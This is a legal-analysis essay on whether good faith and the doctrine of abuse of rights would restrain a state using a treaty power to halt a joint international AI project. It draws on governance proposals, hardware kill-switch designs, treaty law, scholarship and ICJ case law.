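# Abuse of rights and good faith as limits on a state's power to halt a joint AI project

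## Halt powers in proposed joint AI projects, and how treaties bind states

Abuse of rights is a legal doctrine under which a state's exercise of a right can be unlawful, for instance when the state uses it for a purpose the right was never meant to serve. In international law, the doctrine usually rests on good faith, the duty to carry out a treaty honestly, reasonably and in keeping with its purpose. Lawyers have argued over the doctrine for about a century, and its status is still disputed. Proposals for governments to build advanced AI together would give it a new application. Some of these proposals would let a single government stop the work, which it might do because it fears an accident or because it wants something else from its partners.

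A halt power is a right under an agreement that lets one member, or a minority of members, stop a joint AI project's training or deployment. Training is the long computation that forms an AI model, and deployment is the model's release into use. As far as public sources show, no joint AI project with a halt power exists and no agreement creating one is in force, so the existing law on abuse of rights and good faith applies to AI by analogy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI made a similar promise to halt development of their most advanced models past certain risk thresholds, but it had no legal force (Fortune, 2024).

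### Why designers want a halt that one member can use

A joint project could decide to stop by vote. The case for letting one member stop it alone is that a needless halt wastes money and time, while continuing a run that should have stopped may do irreversible harm. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) applies this reasoning to a project that the US government would run alone, arguing that loss of control over AI systems more powerful than people would be irreversible, so technical staff as well as leaders should have a channel for calling an emergency pause. The argument is stronger for a project between states, because votes take time and the member with the most votes may be the one the others fear.

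Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that one could see a veto for every major stakeholder as desirable, since the development of advanced AI would affect all of humanity and perhaps its survival. This argument from consent goes further than the argument from accidents, because a state with such a veto could refuse to agree to a particular run without pointing to any danger in it. The difference matters legally because showing that a state misused a power requires first establishing what the power was for.

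Aarne and Petrie warn that a state able to block the whole system could extract excessive concessions from the other members. In their worst case, a state secretly frees its own chips from the controls and then disables everyone else's. They also note that some people would welcome this leverage as a way to press for a fairer distribution of benefits or greater safety. People could therefore disagree about whether a state that halts the project to get a larger share of the profits is blackmailing the other members or using the scheme as intended.

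### What the proposals provide

The proposal closest to a joint laboratory is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a note dated 26 January 2026 from the research organisation Forethought, which describes it as closer to work in progress than its usual publications. The note defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would follow equity, with 52 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for the other eight founders together. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States. All the data centres would have kill switches that the leadership of every founding member could access.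 The switches are meant to guard against defection by the United States, such as an attempt to take full control of the data centres once AGI exists.

The note does not specify how many founders must agree to use a switch. For the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the founders would each hold encrypted parts, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the whole. The natural reading is that one founder can use a switch alone. On that reading, any of the eight smaller founders could stop the work, even though they would average less than 2 per cent of the votes each and the United States could outvote any of them on most questions.

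The plain-English draft of the founding treaty in the note's appendix covers membership, equity, voting and the location of the computers, but has no clause on the switches or on disputes. A founder could therefore use its switch but would have no written right to do so. The United States could argue that continuing a run is an ordinary decision, which needs only a simple majority, and that it holds that majority.

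*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a ban on dangerous AI development, without a joint laboratory. Training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) would be illegal, and runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would be the highest body. Article VII lists methods for checking how states use their chips, including remote deactivation, which would let the Council disable chips "if compliance cannot be verified".

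The Council makes proactive decisions by consensus, so presumably neither Washington nor Beijing could use this halt mechanism to deactivate chips over the other's objection. Either country alone can keep a run in the middle band from starting, however, because Article IV requires written approval from both countries' inspectors and lets either side withhold it. Once a run has begun, the agreement's technical body may order a pause if monitoring reveals worrisome capabilities or behaviour, but any Council member can veto that body's decisions. Disputes also go to the Council, so its two most powerful members judge their own conduct. The paper appeared in a journal under the same title in July 2026, and in that version Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) still wrote that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

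Finke's July 2026 workshop paper, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes the purest form of a one-state halt, in which signatories hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and each can halt development by withholding its key. Finke credits the idea to earlier writers, including Aarne and Petrie, but the paper's analysis assumes that signatories lack any such capacity and comply mainly to protect their reputations.

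Aarne and Petrie explain how withholding a signature could stop AI chips. Each chip would carry a tamper-resistant processor that accepts new firmware (the chip's built-in software) only if every one of a set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, has signed it cryptographically. Each update would expire, for example after three months, and a chip without a valid update would lock down. An approver could therefore stop the chips by refusing to sign a new update and waiting for the current one to expire. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a related design, in which a licence permits a fixed amount of computation. When the chip has used it up, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator obtains another licence.

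Finke's one-sentence description gives a single state a stronger halt power than the design Aarne and Petrie present first. Their basic configuration lets some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the old firmware so that no single approver can hold the system hostage. One state can halt the system alone only in a variant they discuss separately, in which the parties consider the veto desirable. Even then, the chips might fall back on a restricted set of permitted uses and keep running existing services while research stops.

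An approver that withholds its signature is declining to act, unlike a founder that switches the project off. This difference can matter legally because a treaty might require the approver to sign unless it has a good reason not to. Refusing without such a reason could then be an ordinary breach of the treaty, and the doctrine of abuse of rights would not be needed.

The mechanisms also differ in how soon anyone could build them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates data-centre controls, including kill switches for chips, as facing no technological hurdles. It puts controls inside the chips in its lowest class, for technologies without working prototypes. Scher and colleagues expected on-chip mechanisms that could withstand covert attack by a competent state to take another two to five years. A laboratory founded soon would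 probably have kill switches, and its lawyers would have to draft provisions for them.

### Rights, obligations and consent

A treaty is an agreement between states, normally in writing, that international law governs. It binds a state because the state agreed to it. States also owe each other duties under custom, which is the general practice they follow as law, and under general principles of law. These principles are rules that national legal systems share widely enough for international tribunals to borrow them, such as the rule that whoever does damage by breaking an obligation must repair it. A general principle can bind a state even if no clause of its treaty contains it, which is why supporters of abuse of rights have often wanted the doctrine to count as one.

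Using a right has different legal consequences from breaking an obligation. Suppose a treaty obliges each member to supply electricity to a shared data centre, and one member cuts the power. That member has breached the treaty and owes reparation unless it has an excuse such as necessity, which covers only acts that protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. Now suppose the treaty gives each member a right to suspend training, and one member uses it. The others may lose just as much money, but loss by itself is not a breach, and the halting state needs no excuse for doing what the treaty allows. The doctrine of abuse of rights is an attempt to hold states liable in some of these cases. It is not needed where a state exceeds its right, for example by shutting down deployment under a clause that covers only training, because that is a plain breach.

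Halting is also different from leaving. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a party may withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time with the consent of all the parties. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 rules out withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Article 62 lets a state rely on a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the change was unforeseen, removes an essential basis of the state's consent, and radically transforms its remaining obligations. Finke thinks a likely example is the emergence of an outside state with a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the signatories. A member using a halt power doesn't have to meet these conditions, because it stays in the project with its votes and duties and only stops one activity for a time. An indefinite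 halt, though, begins to look like termination by one state, which Article 54 doesn't allow unless the treaty provides for it.

An international court or tribunal can decide a dispute between states only if they have consented to its jurisdiction, even when the breach is clear. States can consent in a clause of the treaty, in a special agreement after a dispute arises, or in a standing declaration accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations. The terms of their consent also limit what a tribunal can decide, so arbitrators with power over disputes about one treaty cannot hear every grievance between its members. An injured member would have to find consent outside Forethought's draft.

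### The model clause

None of these drafts combines a written one-state halt right with outside adjudication, so testing the law takes an invented clause. The following appears in no treaty or proposal:

> Any founding member may suspend a training run of the Laboratory where it considers that continuing the run creates a serious safety risk. Disputes over the interpretation or application of this Agreement shall go to arbitration.

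The Laboratory is also imaginary. It has nine founding members, as in Forethought's plan. Each day its computers stand idle costs $10 million, so a thirty-day halt costs $300 million. The daily cost is an assumption for the sake of argument, not an estimate for any real facility.

The most important words are "where it considers", which make the halting state's own assessment the condition for a halt. Lawyers call such a clause self-judging. If it instead read "where continuing the run creates a serious safety risk", arbitrators could hear experts and decide whether the risk existed. Under the actual wording, they may be able to ask only whether the state honestly held its view, or they may also be able to ask whether a reasonable government could have held it. The clause also sets no time limit, does not require the state to give reasons, and gives the other eight members no role. A drafter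 worried about accidents might leave these requirements out deliberately, since each would slow or discourage a halt.

### Five premises

The claim to test is that good faith restrains a member that uses this clause, and that a tribunal could later rule its halt an abuse of right, with some practical effect. This claim holds only if all of the following are true.

1. **A halt is the use of a treaty right.** The model clause makes this easy, because it confers the right in so many words. It would be a contested point under Forethought's draft treaty, where the switches have no clause behind them.

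2. **Good faith limits rights of this kind.** It is common ground that states must perform their obligations in good faith. Whether the same duty also restricts a state in using a power that its partners freely gave it is a further question, and sceptics can say that the partners should have written the restriction down.

3. **The limit yields a usable test even where the clause defers to the state.** A ban on "abuse" is of little use to arbitrators who cannot tell an abusive halt from an over-cautious one. They would need something to look for, such as a demand for trade concessions made on the day of the halt, and a reason to think that "where it considers" lets them look.

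4. **Some tribunal has jurisdiction.** The arbitration clause supplies consent for disputes over the Agreement's "interpretation or application". The halting state could still argue that its safety judgement is not a matter of interpretation or application at all.

5. **The ruling would have an effect.** An award that arrives two years after a thirty-day halt cannot give the Laboratory its month back. It might lead to payment of some of the $300 million, or make the next member more careful, and if it did neither the other eight would have won very little.

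## What good faith and abuse of rights mean, and whether they bind

A member that halts a run under the model clause uses a right that its partners gave it. To call the halt unlawful, the other eight members need a rule that limits rights as well as one that enforces obligations. The usual starting point is Article 26 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which does not mention rights but says that every treaty in force binds its parties "and must be performed by them in good faith". The International Court of Justice treats the article as customary law, so the rule also applies to states that never joined the Convention.

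Article 300 of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea mentions both good faith and abuse of rights. Parties must "fulfil in good faith the obligations assumed under this Convention" and must exercise the rights, jurisdictions and freedoms it recognises "in a manner which would not constitute an abuse of right". Kiss (2006), in *Abuse of Rights*, an entry in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of Public International Law, calls this the most explicit recognition of the prohibition. However, the article covers only rights under that Convention, and a state cannot base a claim on it alone. Lo Giacco (2024), in *Exercising Discretion Against the General Interest*, describes Saint Vincent and the Grenadines' attempt to do so in the M/V "Louisa" case. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea declined jurisdiction in 2013 because the claimant had not identified another provision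 of the Convention to which the prohibition could apply.

The difference in wording between the two articles can support either side. Article 300 covers obligations and rights in separate halves of the sentence, which suggests that a duty to perform in good faith does not automatically cover the use of rights. But the drafters may only have spelled out what good faith already required. Members of an AI agreement without its own version of Article 300 would be left to argue about which reading is right.

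### Origins in private law

The doctrine of abuse of rights began in disputes between neighbours. Medieval jurists drew on Roman sources for the principle that having a right does not justify deliberate harm, and they used it mainly against unsuitable building, according to Antonio Gambaro's *Abuse of rights in civil law tradition*. The modern doctrine grew out of French court decisions in the second half of the nineteenth century. Lauterpacht (1933), in *The Function of Law in the International Community*, discusses landowners who dig a well only to drain a neighbour's spring. A court in Lyon held an owner liable in such a case in 1856. In England, *Mayor of Bradford v Pickles* (1895) rejected this approach, holding that a malicious motive cannot make a lawful use of property unlawful.

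Around 1900 the French jurist Louis Josserand turned the French decisions into a general theory. He held that each right has a function, and that a holder who uses the right against that function abuses it. Garibaldi's *Abuse of Rights in Investment Disputes* (2021) describes this theory as a political programme against the individualism of the existing law.

Other countries adopted different versions. Article 226 of the German Civil Code of 1900 bars the exercise of a right only if it "can only have the purpose of causing harm to another". The Swiss Civil Code of 1907 is broader. It requires everyone to exercise rights and perform obligations in good faith, and it denies legal protection to the manifest abuse of a right.

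Which version of abuse of rights applies can decide a case. Suppose a member of the Laboratory halts a run to make its partners give it a larger share of the profits. Article 226 would not prohibit the halt, because the member wants money and harming its partners is only the means. Under Josserand's theory, the halt is an abuse if the function of the halt power is safety.

The doctrine reached international law in 1920, during the drafting of the statute of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's Court. A member of the drafting committee gave the ban on abuse as an example of a general principle of law. The Greek jurist Nikolaos Politis argued for the doctrine in lectures at The Hague in 1925. Two years later the Institute of International Law, a learned society, divided over the question and eventually dropped it.

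Lauterpacht, who later became a judge of the International Court, gave the doctrine its most ambitious form. He argued that because the community confers rights, it cannot tolerate their anti-social use. In his view, exercising a right becomes abusive when it sacrifices an important interest to a less important one, and the holder's intention may matter but need not. He thought states needed the doctrine more than individuals did, because the international community has no legislature to forbid newly harmful activities as a national legislature can. Judges would therefore have to adapt the law to new conditions.

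Cheng's *General Principles of Law as applied by International Courts and Tribunals* (1953) relied instead on what the parties to a treaty had agreed. Suppose state A grants the people of state B the right to fish in its waters, and then passes conservation laws so severe that the right becomes worthless. State A has the power to protect its fisheries, but using it this unreasonably defeats the bargain. Cheng treats this as an abuse of right and a failure to carry out the treaty in good faith.

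Under Lauterpacht's version, arbitrators could condemn an honest halt if they thought the model's benefits to the world outweighed the member's caution. Under Cheng's, they would have to ask what the nine founders meant the halt power to do. Cheng's version suits a power created by treaty better because it preserves the founders' own choice between speed and caution.

### Three forms of abuse

Kiss divides abuse of rights between states into three situations. In each, a state injures another by using a right it holds.

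In one of them, a state uses its right in a way that hinders other states from using theirs. Kiss's examples are shared resources such as migratory species and radio frequencies. Because each state has a legitimate claim, their interests have to be balanced. Kiss finds an abuse only where the injury to one state exceeds the benefit to the other. Suppose the Laboratory's agreement also gives each member one month a year on the computers for its own research. During one member's month, another member halts the run for all thirty days over a doubt that its engineers could have settled in two. A two-day halt would have cost $20 million. The other twenty-eight days cost another $280 million and use up the rest of the first member's turn without making anyone safer.

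A state may also intentionally use a right for an end other than the one for which the right exists. French administrative lawyers call this *détournement de pouvoir*, or misuse of power. Suppose a member's engineers find nothing wrong with a run, but the member halts it a week before a vote on dividing the profits and announces a safety concern. In private, it offers to lift the halt in return for a larger share. Even if the member wishes its partners no harm, the halt is an abuse of this kind, because the member is using a safety power as a bargaining tool.

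The remaining form is arbitrary use, which requires neither bad faith nor an intention to harm. Kiss mentions a state that has a general right to expel foreigners but does so arbitrarily. In the Laboratory, a minister might read an alarming newspaper report about an unrelated model, order a halt that afternoon and refuse to look at the run's test results. The minister is sincerely afraid, but has no reason to connect the fear with this run.

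This last form is the most troublesome for a safety clause. A government that acts quickly on poor information will sometimes look arbitrary afterwards, and the founders may have created the halt power for those occasions. If arbitrators can hold an honest member liable for $300 million because it investigated too little, members may wait for better evidence while the run continues.

### Abuse of process, plain breach and necessity

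Abuse of process is the misuse of court proceedings. A typical allegation is that an investor reorganised its companies to claim under a treaty that did not previously protect it. Vyalkov (2025) considers the law on such reorganisations and on multiple parallel claims relatively well settled, and the abuse of substantive rights the harder subject. A Laboratory member that started three arbitrations over the same halt might be abusing process even if the halt itself was outrageous.

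How much weight recent awards deserve depends on whether a dispute is between an investor and a state or between states. Garibaldi finds that tribunals in investor-state disputes have applied versions of abuse of rights with growing confidence over two decades, but that the doctrine's position between states has hardly changed since the end of the twentieth century. A tribunal that refuses to let an investor manipulate its jurisdiction is protecting its own proceedings. It does not follow that a tribunal may examine why a government used a treaty power.

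A plain breach is simpler to complain about. If the agreement required a day's notice of any halt and a member gave none, the others could object without discussing its motives.

The state that acted pleads necessity, whereas the injured states allege abuse of rights. A member that relied on the model clause to halt the project would need to plead necessity only if the clause failed to protect it, for instance because arbitrators had found the halt abusive.

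### The argument that the doctrine binds

Supporters can derive the doctrine from Article 26 in a few steps:

1. States must perform their treaties in good faith.
2. Exercising a right under a treaty is part of performing the treaty.
3. A state that exercises a right abusively does not act in good faith.
4. Therefore the abusive exercise of a treaty right is unlawful.

Hardly anyone disputes that good faith is a well-established norm. Even Garibaldi, one of the strongest critics of the abuse of rights doctrine, accepts this. However, the International Court of Justice has held that good faith creates no obligation by itself.

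The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Lo Giacco defends it from the wording of the Vienna Convention, which applies good faith to the performance of a treaty as a whole. On that reading, it is reasonable to assume that good faith also covers rights, powers and freedoms under the treaty. Cheng likewise held that performing a treaty in good faith includes a duty not to abuse the rights it confers.

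One of Cheng's examples involves a right similar to a halt power. A party that is free to leave a treaty at any time should not leave as soon as it learns that its partner is about to invoke the treaty, because the treaty would then have no practical effect. Good faith therefore limits even an unconditional right to leave. The authority for this is weak, since Cheng cites a dissenting opinion that Judge Dionisio Anzilotti gave in 1939. Cheng adds a qualification that would help a halting member. A party that can leave only at fixed intervals may do so at the end of one, even if its partner has just announced that it will invoke the treaty, so awkward timing alone does not show bad faith.

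The third premise depends on what "good faith" means, though it looks true by definition. Lo Giacco, following the Swiss scholar Robert Kolb, distinguishes between good faith as a general principle, as a state of mind, and as an objective standard of conduct. The member bargaining for a larger share lacks good faith in either of the last two senses, since it knows that its stated reason is false. The frightened minister is honest, and lacks good faith only if it also requires reasonable conduct. So the argument from Article 26 covers misuse of purpose directly, but covers arbitrary use only if good faith includes reasonableness. Cheng assumes that it does when condemning the unreasonable fishing laws.

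The same conclusion can be reached without Article 26. If nearly all national legal systems forbid the abuse of rights, the ban may be a general principle of law that binds states without a treaty. Lauterpacht argued that even English law forbids such abuse. English judges had no general doctrine, but the law of torts (civil wrongs such as nuisance) was largely a list of the uses of rights that society had come to regard as abusive. On this view, *Bradford v Pickles* meant only that the law did not yet treat draining a neighbour's spring as an abuse.

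Garibaldi rejects this inference because common-law countries restrict particular rights by particular rules, which are equivalent to a general ban only in the trivial sense that both restrict rights. Even if every country had some rule against misuse, it would not follow that they all shared the same rule. Garibaldi compares the argument to saying that because all Greeks have mothers and Helen is a mother, Helen is the mother of all Greeks.

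This objection is good against a general doctrine covering every right, but weaker against a narrower principle about public power. English courts do not stop the malicious well-digger, but they will set aside a public body's decision made in bad faith or for an improper purpose. Kiss also cites controls on the discretion of public authorities in common-law countries, while noting how much the methods vary. A member that stops a shared project under a treaty resembles a public body using a conferred power at least as much as it resembles a landowner digging on private land. This is an analogy, however, and no international court appears to have relied on it to limit a power like the one in the model clause.

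### Whether a duty about obligations extends to rights

Garibaldi objects mainly to the second premise. Good faith governs how a state carries out its obligations, and because an obligation concerns defined conduct, good faith adds only a little to what the state must do. Rights, by contrast, cover a vast range of unspecified conduct, because international law permits whatever it does not prohibit. A general duty to exercise those rights in good faith would change the structure of the whole system. Garibaldi accepts that states could choose such a change, but argues that nobody can deduce it from a duty to perform obligations in good faith. Paulsson (2020), in *An Idealistic but Troublesome Impulse*, likewise denies that abuse of rights is a necessary corollary of good faith.

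As a lawyer, Garibaldi led the case for investors in two disputes with Venezuela in which abuse of rights was at issue. Later, as an arbitrator, he accepted in an unpublished dissent that good faith could support the doctrine. He changed his mind after reading Paulsson's book and reviewing the evidence again.

He also concedes that good faith controls rights that exist only within the performance of an obligation, such as a state's freedom to choose how it will do what it has promised. Using such a right dishonestly is the same as performing the obligation dishonestly. His example is France's obligation to keep customs-free zones on the Swiss border. France could police its frontier, but it could not set up a customs barrier and call it a police cordon.

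The concession may cover the model clause, depending on whether the Laboratory's agreement also obliges every member to support approved training runs. That could matter more than the century of argument over the doctrine. If the agreement does contain this obligation, the halt clause is an exception to it, and a member that invents a safety risk to escape the obligation is performing it in bad faith. Cheng would call the halt an abuse of right and Garibaldi would call it a breach, but both would find it unlawful. If the agreement only sets up the computers, divides the votes and grants the halt power, the power is not an exception to any obligation, and Garibaldi's objection applies in full.

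The objection also may not apply to halt powers. It is meant to protect states' freedom to do what no rule forbids. Without the model clause, a founder would have no right to stop computers in another founder's territory. Its partners granted it that power and stated the condition for using it, so reading a limit into the grant takes away no freedom the state had before it joined. Sceptics can answer that the partners also wrote "where it considers", knowing what the words meant, and that arbitrators should not correct the partners' drafting for them.

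### The problem of vague criteria

Another objection, made by Paulsson, is that any definition of abuse depends on open-ended terms that make outcomes hard to predict. His book collects 34 criteria of abuse from legislation, judgments and scholarly writing, and Garibaldi picks out six that are common in national law. The table applies those six to the member that halts a run for thirty days, at a cost of $300 million, to obtain a larger share of the profits.

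| Criterion | Is the halt abusive? |
|---|---|
| The holder's only aim is to cause harm | No, it wants a larger share |
| The holder gains nothing from the act | No, it may gain a great deal |
| The holder had an equally good and less harmful option | Only if negotiation would have worked as well |
| The holder acts in bad faith | Yes, if it claims a risk it does not believe in |
| The harm is out of all proportion to the benefit | Depends on the value of the extra share |
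| The use contradicts the purpose of the right | Yes, if the power exists only for safety |

Two governments could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from this table. The International Law Association's *Abuse of rights in international law*, which supports the doctrine, accepts that the criteria must be precisely identified before the concept can be fully operational.

Of the six tests, Garibaldi is most critical of the test of purpose, because someone has to decide what a right is for. Josserand held that a right's purpose was its social function, which in practice meant the judge's view of society's interests. The Russian civil code of 1964 withdrew protection from rights exercised against their purpose "in a socialist society". Garibaldi argues that the test replaces the right-holder's state of mind with the judge's.

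Yet Garibaldi finds the same test easier to justify for public officials, who normally receive a power for a limited purpose. The criticism is therefore strongest where a right has no stated purpose, as with ownership of land or a state's general freedom of action. The model clause does state a purpose, since it ties the halt to "a serious safety risk". Arbitrators would not need a theory of society to see that halting the project to gain a larger share of the profits falls outside that purpose.

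The answer would change if the founders had wanted a veto like the one Aarne and Petrie discuss, to ensure that no run could go ahead without every major state's consent. A member that refused because it disliked the distribution of benefits might then be using the veto as intended. Arbitrators could not use the test of purpose to determine which kind of power the founders created. They would have to look to the text and the founders' common intention, and in a badly drafted agreement that evidence might point both ways.

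### Whether other rules already do the work

Some critics think the doctrine adds nothing. The French jurist Marcel Planiol argued that a right stops where abuse begins, because the same act cannot both comply with the law and violate it. Roberto Ago, who led the United Nations International Law Commission's work on state responsibility, similarly argued that a state that breaks a rule against abusing a power has violated an obligation, and that there is no separate wrong called abuse. The Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility omit the doctrine, although an earlier rapporteur had proposed including it. The omission is weak evidence against the doctrine, because the articles mainly set out what follows from a breach and leave other rules to define which acts are breaches.

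Garibaldi, despite his scepticism, shows why Planiol's contradiction is only apparent. Whether a right exists depends on which set of rules one consults. A member of the Laboratory may have a right to halt under the model clause alone, but not under the whole agreement and general international law. People who speak of abusing the right mean that the wider law forbids an act the clause allows. Garibaldi adds that a ban on abuse takes away part of the right, although its supporters claim that it regulates only how the right is exercised. This is a drawback for the Laboratory, because a cautious member may decide not to risk a halt that arbitrators could later condemn.

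In 1958 Jean-David Roulet, a Swiss scholar who had studied under Cheng, published a book arguing that the theory of abuse of rights was artificial and could not serve as a rule of international law. Cheng wrote an admiring preface but declined to take a position on the theory's place in international law. Paulsson emphasizes this because so many writers cite Cheng as authority for the theory. The preface does make citing Cheng less persuasive, but it doesn't affect the strength of the argument about defeating a treaty's bargain.

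It can be hard to tell whether a decision depends on abuse of rights, as an 1843 arbitration shows. The King of Prussia decided a dispute between Britain and France over the closing of ports on the coast of Portendic, in French Senegal. France had the right to close them, but the King required reparation because those regularly admitted to the ports had not received due notice. Lauterpacht counted the award as an application of abuse of rights. The Italian jurist Arrigo Cavaglieri had argued in 1929 that France's wrong was breaking a duty to give notice. Lauterpacht was unconvinced, but Cavaglieri's explanation is simpler, at least if the duty of notice already existed in 1843.

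Lauterpacht had better evidence in the arbitrations over the expulsion of foreigners, which many writers thought was at a state's absolute discretion. In the Boffolo case, one of the Venezuelan arbitrations of 1903, the arbitrator accepted the right to expel but held that the state must, when the occasion demands, give its reasons to an international tribunal and bear the consequences if they are insufficient. The limit concerned the state's reasons for using its discretion, which is close to what the Laboratory's other members would want arbitrators to examine. The Faber case, from the same series, is less helpful to them. The umpire treated Venezuela as the sole judge of whether closing its rivers was necessary and refused to review the decision, although he remarked that the circumstances obviously called for such a decision.

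Lauterpacht answers the charge that the doctrine is redundant by arguing that national law can manage without it because national law has already turned the common abuses into specific rules. International law has far fewer such rules. A new AI agreement also has few, because its drafters cannot foresee every improper reason for a halt. In a recent version of the argument, Lo Giacco says that treaties often leave states a choice of means, so a tribunal faced with an allegation of bad faith needs a framework for deciding when a state has misused that choice. The doctrine supplies one, but it cannot create the right or obligation to which a tribunal applies it.

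A century of practice has not settled whether the doctrine of abuse of rights binds states. Kiss reports that governments have often accused one another of abusing rights, and that international courts have mentioned the principle without resting a judgment on it. Garibaldi sees too little practice to establish a custom. That seems right, because a state that accuses another of abuse in one case has not accepted the rule for itself in the next. Paulsson, in *The Unruly Notion of Abuse of Rights*, stresses that the International Court has never decided a case based on the doctrine. Michael Byers, a Canadian scholar who defended the doctrine in 2002, pointed out that the Court has never rejected it either. Both are correct, but neither point shows that the doctrine binds. The clearest endorsement by an international tribunal came from the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body in 1998, in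 a case about the chapeau of GATT Article XX.

### The form that best survives the objections

The doctrine is strongest when a treaty gives a state a power for a stated purpose and the state uses it for a different one. Such a power is not part of a state's general freedom, so the objection about rights and obligations is weaker. Because the treaty states the purpose, much of the complaint about vagueness is also answered. If the treaty also obliges members to support the project, a dishonest halt would be unlawful even on Garibaldi's reasoning, though not as an abuse of rights.

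The law of international organisations gives this version more support. Kiss treats the ban on abuse as disputed in general international law but uncontested inside international institutions, where abuse takes the form of using a power arbitrarily or for the wrong purpose. One of Kiss's examples is Article 10 of the 1951 treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community. It let the Community's court annul a member state's abusive veto over appointments to the High Authority, the Community's executive body. Governments have therefore accepted at least once that judges may strike down a state's veto as abusive. But they did so in an express clause, and most findings of abuse inside institutions concern the treatment of staff. A founder of the Laboratory could fairly argue that neither the clause nor the staff cases show what arbitrators may do to a member state when the agreement has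 no such clause.

Arbitrary use is a weaker ground for condemning a halt, because it depends on reading a standard of reasonableness into good faith, and the words "where it considers" may be meant to exclude that standard. Obstruction of other members' rights is weaker still. It requires arbitrators to weigh one member's safety concern against another's lost computing time, and every halt deprives the other members of computing time, as the founders knew when they agreed to the clause.

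## How the International Court of Justice has judged claims of misused rights

Neither the International Court of Justice nor its predecessor has ever decided a case by finding that a state abused a right. Halil Rahman Basaran's *Abuse of Rights in International Law* (2026) confirms this finding, which Garibaldi and Paulsson had reported earlier. Basaran suggests that the Court treats motive as irrelevant when an act is lawful on its face, and adds that no state has yet brought it compelling evidence of another's abuse. Liakopoulos's *International Court of Justice Judges' Dissenting Opinions and the Abuse of Right* (2023) recalls the French jurist Paul Reuter's 1961 observation that the Court mentions abuse of rights as a warning when it is not applying the doctrine, and leaves it out when it could apply it. Several later rulings fit that description. Still, the Court has limited how states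 may use their rights, usually without calling the limit a ban on abuse.

### Misuse is possible, but the Court does not presume it

*Certain German Interests in Polish Upper Silesia* (1926) concerned a state's right to sell its own property. Under the Treaty of Versailles, Germany stood to lose part of Upper Silesia to Poland, along with the state property there. In December 1919, after signing the treaty but seventeen days before it took effect, Germany sold a nitrate factory at Chorzów to a private company. Poland later took the factory and argued that Germany had misused its right to sell it.

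The Permanent Court accepted that misusing the right to sell could turn a sale into a breach of the treaty. But it held that misuse "cannot be presumed" and that the state alleging it has to prove it. The International Court of Justice quoted this passage in *Immunities and Criminal Proceedings* (2018). Poland failed to prove misuse. The judges thought the sale was part of the normal administration of public property, and that Germany had not designed it to gain an illicit advantage or deprive Poland of something it was owed.

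If one member of the Laboratory halted a run a week before a vote on profits, the timing would be suspicious, as it was when Germany made its sale. But like Poland, the other eight members would need more than timing to show an abuse of rights. They would need evidence of what the member was trying to achieve, or of how far it had departed from its normal way of handling safety warnings.

*Free Zones of Upper Savoy and the District of Gex* (1932) concerned old treaties that obliged France to keep its customs line back from parts of the Swiss border. The Court enforced that obligation but refused to stop France from collecting other taxes at the border. No treaty text took away that right, and the judges resolved doubts about limits on sovereignty in the state's favour. They made a reservation for abuse, the source of Garibaldi's example of the disguised customs barrier, but repeated that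 they could not presume an abuse.

This was a warning about what France might do later, so nobody had to prove anything and France lost nothing. Arbitrators could easily say something similar about the model clause. If the eight asked them to declare that no member may use a safety halt as a cover for bargaining, they might well agree, but the next member to call a halt would still be presumed honest.

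### A vote with a price attached

The dispute behind the Court's 1948 advisory opinion on admission to the United Nations is closer to the bargaining halt. In 1947 the Soviet Union refused to support admitting Italy and Finland unless Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania were admitted too. The General Assembly asked the Court whether a member could lawfully do this. Article 4 of the UN Charter opens membership to peace-loving states that accept the Charter's obligations and, in the judgment of the organisation, are able and willing to carry them out.

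The Court answered, by nine votes to six, that a member that accepts that an applicant meets the conditions in Article 4 may not make its vote depend on something else, such as the admission of another state. It read those conditions as a complete list. The article leaves it to the organisation to judge whether an applicant qualifies, but the Court did not think this allowed members to add new qualifications.

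By the same reasoning, if a member of the Laboratory admits that a run is safe, it may not keep the run halted until its partners offer it a larger share of the profits. The words "where it considers" let the member judge whether there is a serious safety risk, but they don't add a second ground for halting.

A more careful member could avoid this result. The Court stressed that it was examining the conditions a member states openly, because nobody can control the reasons in a voter's mind. It also allowed members to weigh any factor that they could reasonably and in good faith connect with the conditions in Article 4. A member that wanted money could therefore stay silent about it and cite weak security at a data centre, or the resignation of some of the Laboratory's safety staff. Both are reasonably connected with safety, so the eight would again have to prove what the member really wanted.

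Four of the six dissenters, Judges Basdevant, Winiarski, McNair and Read, wrote a joint opinion. They thought admission was a political decision in which members could consider political factors, as long as they acted in good faith and respected the Charter's purposes. The majority and these four disagreed about whether the list was closed, but both accepted that good faith limited a member's vote. The dissenters' reading is harder to apply to the model clause because its only condition is technical.

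The opinion was not binding and did not end the deadlock. In December 1955, as part of a political deal, the UN admitted sixteen states together, including all five from the 1947 dispute.

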